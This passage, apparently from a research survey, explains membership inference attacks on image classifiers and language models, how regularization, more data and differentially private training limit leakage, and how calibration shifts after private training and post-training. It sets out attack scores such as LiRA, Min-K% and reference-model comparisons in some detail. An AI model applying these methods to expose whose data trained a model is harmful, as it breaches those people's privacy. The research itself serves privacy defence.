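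A particular model can still be vulnerable even if results vary across training runs. Someone whose photograph was used to train a deployed network is exposed to attacks on that network, even if the same attacks would not have detected the photograph after retraining.

### Comparing regularizers one at a time

The networks above combined several methods. Kaya and colleagues tested eight methods separately, starting from networks with almost no regularization. They used the loss and probability attacks from their label-smoothing experiments, and both attacks predate LiRA. The table shows how much each method changed the attacks' advantage on CIFAR-100. Each result is for the setting that most weakened the loss attack while keeping at least 95% of the original accuracy.

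| Method | Accuracy | Loss attack | Probability attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | −4.4% | −79.8% | −87.6% |
| Distillation | −4.2% | −68.6% | −99.4% |
| Spatial dropout | −2.0% | −52.9% | −53.1% |
| Label smoothing | +5.6% | −36.4% | +23.4% |
| Weight decay | −2.4% | −18.9% | +26.6% |
| Ordinary dropout | −1.4% | −7.8% | −9.4% |
| Early stopping | −1.1% | −7.7% | −1.4% |

Distillation trains a second network to match the softened probabilities of the first. Spatial dropout switches off whole groups of related units instead of individual units. The eighth method, adding random noise to the images, reduced the loss attack's advantage by only 2.9%.

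Weight decay strengthened the probability attack here, as label smoothing did, although it limits the growth of margins. Limiting confidence on all images does not necessarily reduce the gap in confidence between members and non-members. Random cropping is better suited to reducing that gap because the network rarely sees exactly the same image twice.

When Kaya and colleagues chose settings for accuracy alone, regularization reduced the loss attack's advantage by only 14% on average on CIFAR-100. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found much larger reductions with little or no loss of test accuracy, probably because they combined methods and selected the combination partly for privacy. Combinations don't always preserve accuracy. Cropping with distillation cut the loss attack's advantage by 93% but lowered accuracy by 10%, and cropping with spatial dropout lowered accuracy by 31%.

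Kaya and colleagues also checked whether the weakened attacks missed remaining differences in how a network treats training and test images. They altered each image gradually until its loss fell below the network's median training loss, and recorded the size of the alteration. If such differences remain, training images need smaller alterations than test images. On CIFAR-10, distillation left the loss attack with an advantage of only 5.4%, but the average alteration was still 22% smaller for training images. With cropping, the advantage was 2.2% and the difference in alteration size was 3.9%.

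This measurement requires full access to the network, and the researchers did not turn it into an attack. But it suggests that distillation hides some differences that cropping removes, which is a reason to be careful with any method tested only against older attacks.

### More examples per class

A developer can also reduce the gap by collecting more data. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) worked out how fast leakage should fall as the amount of data grows, using a simplified model of fine-tuning. The model stores the average of the training examples in each class and scores a new example by its similarity to that average.

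With S examples in a class, adding one particular example moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/S. The average also varies from one training set to another, by an amount proportional to 1/√S. LiRA's power depends on the first quantity divided by the second, which is proportional to 1/√S. For large S, TPR minus FPR at a fixed false-positive rate therefore follows the same rule:

log(TPR − FPR) = −½ log S + a constant.

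Four times as many examples per class should halve the attacker's advantage.

Experiments on real images roughly agreed with the prediction. Tobaben and colleagues trained a new last layer on top of a pretrained Vision Transformer, using several datasets and 256 shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the numbers of classes and of examples per class explained 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the advantage. At higher false-positive rates, the fitted slope for examples per class was close to the predicted −½. Leakage also increased with the number of classes, though less consistently.

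The formula underestimated leakage from the networks that Carlini and colleagues had trained from scratch. These networks learn all their features from the private data, and the simplified model gives no reason to expect the same rule to hold for them.

More data also helps the most exposed examples less. On a dataset of tissue images, the maximum individual advantage fell with a slope of −0.27, so halving it would take about 13 times as much data. Noise may explain some of this slower decline. Each image's risk estimate came from about 128 networks trained on it, and the largest of thousands of such estimates would be well above zero even if no image were at risk.

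Tobaben and colleagues then asked how much data would limit attacks as tightly as a fairly strong formal guarantee (differential privacy with ε = 1, explained below). For a two-class problem, their formula gives 19,000 examples per class to protect the average example at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about seven million to protect the most exposed example at a rate of 10%. Both figures are extrapolations, but few medical datasets come close to the second.

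### Differentially private training

Regularization and extra data reduce leakage without guaranteeing a limit. Differential privacy does guarantee one. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set Y of possible trained models,

P(M(X) is in Y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) is in Y) + δ.

If Y is the set of all models that would lead an attacker to call the record a member, the left-hand side is the true-positive rate for that record and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ for any attack, even if the attacker knows every other record. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than 0.27% of members. With ε = 8 instead, the guarantee would allow an attack that finds more than 99.9% of them.

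The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and takes a step. DP-SGD adds two operations:

1. **Clipping.** If an example's gradient is longer than a limit C, the algorithm shortens it to length C without changing its direction.
2. **Noise.** After averaging B clipped gradients, the algorithm adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/B to every parameter's gradient.

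With C = 1 and B = 100, even a mislabelled photograph whose gradient has length 50 contributes at most 0.01 to the average. If σ = 1, the noise on each parameter also has a standard deviation of 0.01, which makes that contribution hard to detect. Each step leaks a little information, so the final ε depends on the noise, the number of steps and how often each example appears in a batch.

Kaya and colleagues found that a strong differential privacy guarantee (ε = 0.15) reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, by 16.7%. Random cropping weakened the loss attack almost as much and reduced accuracy by 3%. But in their alteration test, the difference between training and test images disappeared only under strong guarantees, with ε below about 2.

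Much weaker guarantees may still stop practical attacks. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that clipping alone considerably weakened LiRA, and that adding a very small amount of noise made it no better than guessing, even though the formal ε was enormous. Without noise, lowering the clipping limit from 10 to 1 reduced test accuracy from 84.0% to 61.3%.

### Private networks can be badly overconfident

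Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, found that DP-SGD worsened calibration, even though it prevents a network from memorizing individual examples. They fine-tuned pretrained text networks and trained classifiers on the features of pretrained image networks, both with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and without it.

| Task | Ordinary: test error | Ordinary: calibration error | Private: test error | Private: calibration error |
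|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.0% | 7.9% | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Food photographs | 17.6% | 3.5% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 13.6% | 7.0% | 17.2% | 16.6% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 8.6% | 2.8% | 15.0% | 14.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 6.8% | 4.3% | 10.8% | 10.5% |

On the three text tasks, the private networks' calibration error almost equals their test error, so they must have assigned nearly full confidence to almost every prediction, including the wrong ones.

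Zhang and colleagues identify clipping as a major cause, and a small calculation shows how it can have this effect. Suppose a two-class model gives the same confidence p to all 100 of its training examples and is right about 90. Each correct example pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − p, and each wrong example pushes it down with a force of p. The forces balance when 90(1 − p) = 10p, which gives p = 0.9, equal to the accuracy.

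Clipping every force at 0.1 limits the total downward force from the wrong examples to 1, so the balance becomes 90(1 − p) = 1 and p rises to 0.989. The model is overconfident by nine percentage points because clipping weakens the examples that would have lowered its confidence. But it gives members and non-members the same confidence, so an attacker can't use the score to tell them apart.

Bu, Wang and Long (2021), in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, also attribute slower and less reliable training to clipping. They prove that, as the step size approaches zero, clipping still affects the path that training follows but the noise does not. Clipping changes the direction of the average gradient because it shortens some gradients more than others. They propose instead shrinking all gradients by the same factor and discarding any that are too long,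 which gives the same privacy guarantee.

Bu and colleagues report that this greatly improves calibration. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it helped on images, reducing the calibration error on food photographs from 15.4% to 10.2%, but made practically no difference on text. One possible reason is that discarding the longest gradients also discards some that come from confident mistakes and would lower the network's confidence.

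High confidence alone does not mean that these private networks leak their training data. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is too weak to rule this out, but Carlini and colleagues' results with even weaker guarantees suggest that LiRA would find few members.

Temperature scaling can correct much of the overconfidence after training. Zhang and colleagues set aside a tenth of the private data and used DP-SGD to fit the temperature to it. Each record is used either for training or for fitting the temperature, so the overall privacy guarantee stays the same. On food photographs, the calibration error fell from 15.4% to 5.4%, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 75.4%. Fitting the temperature without privacy protection gave almost exactly the same calibration error.

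## Language models, whose predictions are usually uncertain

A language model is also a classifier, trained with the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier. Its input is the beginning of a text, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Each token in a training text is the correct label for the text before it, so a document of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 labelled examples. However, pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, does not push most predictions towards certainty.

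A language model's predictions are usually uncertain partly because many continuations are plausible. Suppose "door" comes next in 30% of the texts that contain "She opened the". If the loss counts only whether the next word is "door", a model that gives it a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 2.11. The best prediction gives "door" 0.3 and spreads the rest over "window", "letter" and other words. More data does not remove this kind of uncertainty, which is called aleatoric uncertainty.

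An image classifier can become certain of unpredictable labels by memorizing them over many epochs, but a language model has much less opportunity to do this because it sees most texts only once or a few times. When nearly every batch of text is new, the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text, and overconfidence raises both. Carrell and colleagues' image networks also stayed calibrated when every epoch used new images.

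### Calibration after pretraining

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect calibration. If a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7, lowering that confidence to 0.6 reduces its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on test data. They assume, but only partly prove, that pretraining finds any improvement this easy to learn.

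Earlier studies had found that pretrained models' next-token probabilities are usually well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on whole answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same response. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models with only pretraining, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered directly. Small models did about as well as large ones. When the same models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality of the samples.

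A calibrated model gives high probabilities to predictable text. It will be confident about most of a standard software licence even if it never trained on that copy, and uncertain about much of an unusual physics paper even if the paper was in its training data. This is a serious problem for an attacker who uses likelihood to infer membership.

### Attacks on token likelihood

The simplest attack flags texts with a low average loss per token as training data. A common correction, used in difficulty calibration, subtracts the loss of a reference model. The reference model serves the same purpose as a shadow model.

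| Text | Target's loss | Reference's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence, non-member | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Physics paper, member | 3.00 | 3.05 | −0.05 |

The average loss makes the licence look much more like a member, while the difference correctly ranks the paper as the more likely member. Two other attacks correct for difficulty without a reference model. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib. The other, the neighbourhood attack, compares the loss with that of slightly altered copies of the text.

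Min-K% averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%. It relies on the idea that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very surprising words. Min-K%++ also takes into account how uncertain the model was at each position. As *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) sets out, it calculates

s = (log p − μ)/σ,

where p is the probability of the actual token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under the model's own prediction. It then averages s over the lowest-scoring tokens.

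Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.02. If the model spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens, μ is also log 0.02, so log p − μ is zero and the token is unremarkable. If the model gave another token 0.98, μ is −0.10 and log p − μ is −3.8. Min-K% would treat the actual token identically in both cases.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The table gives AUCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. In the last column, the non-members are Wikipedia articles written more than three years after the members were collected.

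| Attack | Whole Pile | GitHub | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, later non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 51.3% | 67.8% | 51.6% | 68.0% |
| Reference model | 55.8% | 55.9% | 57.9% | 79.6% |
| Min-K% | 52.1% | 68.3% | 51.7% | 71.9% |
| zlib | 51.5% | 69.0% | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Neighbourhood | 51.1% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 62.6% |

Except on GitHub code, no attack scored above 60% when members and non-members came from the same source and period. Duan and colleagues suggest that training for roughly one epoch on a large dataset leaves little trace of any one text. They also found that the boundary between members and non-members is blurred, since on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared in the training data. For arXiv papers, the figure was 39.3%.

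Keeping only non-members whose overlap with the training data was 20% or less raised the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia from 51.6% to 66.6%. These non-members are unusually different from the training data, so the higher AUC does not mean the attack is better at detecting membership.

### Results inflated by differences in date

The last column of the table shows how some earlier studies obtained much better results. Because researchers often don't know exactly what a model trained on, these studies used texts from before its training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Later texts mention new events and use new terms, which makes them less predictable to the model, so an attack can succeed by recognizing when a text was written.

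*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without using any language model. It found 94.7% of the "members" at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack on that benchmark found.

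Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training. Because the training data was in random order, they could use texts from before that point as members and later texts as non-members. Classifiers given only the texts had AUCs between 49.0% and 50.5%, as expected if the two groups are alike. None of the six attacks did significantly better than chance on any model with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

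This test had a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so it could not have distinguished an AUC of 52% from chance. It also does not show whether the attacks are poor or the models contain too little evidence for any attack to use.

### LiRA on language models

To distinguish between these possibilities, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters each, then ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack.

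After one epoch on a typical amount of data for each model's size, the AUC was clearly above chance but always below 70%. It was 69.9% for a model with 85 million parameters and 55.3% for the largest. But when all the models trained on the same amount of data, larger models were easier to attack, so the effect of size depends on how much more data the larger models train on.

LiRA was often wrong even about the texts it ranked as most likely to be members of the training set. Of the top 1,000 for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. An attacker could also identify a member without being able to extract it easily. For the most easily extracted of those 713 texts, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

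Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve. This claim may be too strong, because they reduce each text to its average loss. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that the losses of tokens within a text are correlated across models, and that averaging discards this information.

Suppose the losses of two tokens each vary between models with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Training on the text lowers the first loss by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. The average loss falls by only a quarter of its standard deviation, which is hard to notice. The difference between the two losses changes by 1.6 times its own standard deviation, because the variation they share cancels out.

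Rossi and colleagues therefore fitted LiRA's Gaussians to the whole list of token losses, including the correlations between them. In one experiment, this found up to 87.5 times as many members as an attack using the average loss, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They tested fine-tuned language models and small models trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much the method would help after one epoch of large-scale pretraining.

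### The effect of seeing a document once

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about one billion parameters. After training on four trillion tokens, the model had entered "mid-training", a final stage of pretraining on another 50 billion. The researchers repeated this stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents.

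They had first paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert. The institute's own released model served as a twin that had not seen the inserted documents. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with the chosen document in each pair inserted once.

Inserted documents gained an average of 0.0221 more log-probability per token than their partners. This multiplies a typical token's probability by 1.022, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. The inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is clear on average. The table shows how well different scores detected the effect in individual documents.

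| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 51.9% |
| Min-K% | 52.7% |
| Min-K%++ | 55.9% |
| Average of log p − μ over all tokens | 56.6% |
| Loss compared with the model before mid-training | 60.3% |
| Loss compared with a model trained on the official data in another order | 74.5% |
| Loss compared with the twin | 76.7% |

If the documents' average losses follow a bell curve, an AUC of 51.9% implies a standard deviation of about 0.33, roughly 15 times the effect of membership. The weak attacks therefore fail mainly because differences in difficulty hide the signal. A good reference model removes most of those differences, but an attacker would need to know the training recipe and data well enough to build one.

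Even comparing losses with the twin's did not reliably identify members. With one threshold for all documents, this comparison found 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in 20 were a member, only 17% of the flagged documents would be members. Adjusting each score for how much it varied from token to token raised the share of members found to 8.8%.

Related documents cause much of the remaining difficulty. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and arXiv papers the model never saw gained an average of 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 that membership itself added. An attacker who compares suspected arXiv papers with non-members from other sources could mistake a general improvement on physics or mathematics for evidence of membership.

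Detection rates varied widely between kinds of document. With a separate threshold for each source and a false-positive rate of 1%, comparison with the twin detected 52.0% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. The average effect was similar for both, but it varied much more among papers than among posts.

In a test with a threshold set for arXiv papers, repetition also raised the share of members found, from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The last figures are imprecise because each level had only about 100 pairs.

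Detecting that a model trained on a collection of documents is much easier than identifying a single training document, because the attacker can combine evidence from several documents. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detection at a 5% significance level. With the model from before mid-training as the reference, this took 87 pairs. Both figures assume that the attacker has comparable non-members, which may be hard to find for a real collection.

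### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, such as a company's emails or a hospital's notes, often for several epochs. With this repetition, the model can learn which of many plausible words appears in a particular text. If one note contains "She opened the door", fine-tuning can raise the probability of "door" in that context far above 0.3, as training raises an image classifier's confidence in a memorized label.

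Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by training a 140-million-parameter model from scratch for ten epochs. LiRA's AUC rose from 57.3% after the first epoch to 79.7% after the tenth. In another experiment, which kept the total number of training tokens fixed, one epoch on a full dataset gave an AUC of 62.0%, while two epochs on half of it gave 74.4%. Both experiments support the view that repeated training on the same texts makes them easier to identify as training data, though neither involved fine-tuning.

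An attacker can also use the original pretrained model as a reference for the fine-tuned one if the original is public. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues that the most useful evidence comes from tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. Suppose fine-tuning raises one token's probability from 0.97 to 0.98 and another's from 0.01 to 0.08. The first token's loss falls by only 0.01, while the second's falls by 2.08, even though the model may still give a different token a higher probability.

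A similar attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) selects the tokens with the lowest probabilities. Its score is the fraction of these that have a higher probability in the fine-tuned model than in the reference model. If 18 of 20 do, the score is 0.9. The attack ignores the size of each increase, so one extreme token cannot dominate the score.

In both attacks, the tokens predicted with high confidence are the least informative, because both models may be nearly certain of an easy token. Fine-tuning on hospital notes probably also raises the likelihood of other hospital notes, just as inserting arXiv papers into the training data raised the likelihood of unseen arXiv papers. The attacker therefore needs non-members of the same kind to choose a sensible threshold.

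### Overconfidence after post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by post-training it. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers using cross-entropy. They may then train the model to prefer answers that people rated more highly, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

Rewards favour a different level of confidence from cross-entropy. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, and the first has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives the first answer with probability q and earns one point for being right, its expected reward is

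0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

If the more likely answer is correct with probability 0.6 and a model gives it with probability q, the expected reward is highest when q is 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when q is 0.6. A model that maximizes reward should therefore always give the more likely answer, even though this makes its probabilities overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but further training with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made calibration much worse. Many other post-trained models they tested were overconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found that the pretrained version of Llama 2 was well calibrated, and suggests that post-training may cause overfitting in the chat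 version.

Supervised fine-tuning may also cause overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models visibly overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, whichever dataset they were tuned on. This may be consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Label smoothing reduced the calibration error with little effect on accuracy, but the paper's calibration results do not show whether it also made training data easier to infer, as it often does in image classifiers.

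The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

### Membership signals after post-training

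Banaei and colleagues measured how post-training affects evidence from pretraining. They applied the official post-training recipe to both their model and its twin, then compared the two again on the plain text of the documents.

| After | Average effect of one exposure | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 76.7% | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 73.1% | 3.7% |
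| Preference training | 0.0199 | 70.8% | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 69.7% | 4.7% |

Post-training left 89% of the average effect but made members somewhat harder to separate from non-members overall. It also changed which documents were easy to identify. The AUC fell from 96.2% to 74.5% for StackExchange posts and rose from 71.8% to 73.7% for arXiv papers. A real attacker would probably do worse, since few could give a reference model exactly the same post-training.

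How much a language model leaks about its post-training data seems to depend on the training method. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that likelihood attacks could detect mathematics problems far more easily after one or two epochs of supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, when they detected little. One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a fixed answer, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever correct solutions the model generates. The test had only 64 members and 64 non-members, so it could have missed a weak signal.

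Reinforcement learning can also weaken the evidence left by earlier fine-tuning. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), it made a model more confident in its answers while members' and non-members' log-probabilities converged, and a loss attack's AUC fell from 75.5% to 61.3%.

These studies measured likelihood or entropy but did not test calibration on the same models. They therefore don't establish whether overconfidence itself changes the membership signal or whether post-training affects the two separately.

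A chat model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing that it is 90% sure, but it may have given the tokens of its answer a much lower or higher probability. All the attacks described here use token probabilities. None of these studies tested whether stated confidence differs between members and non-members, so it is still unknown whether an attacker could learn anything from it.
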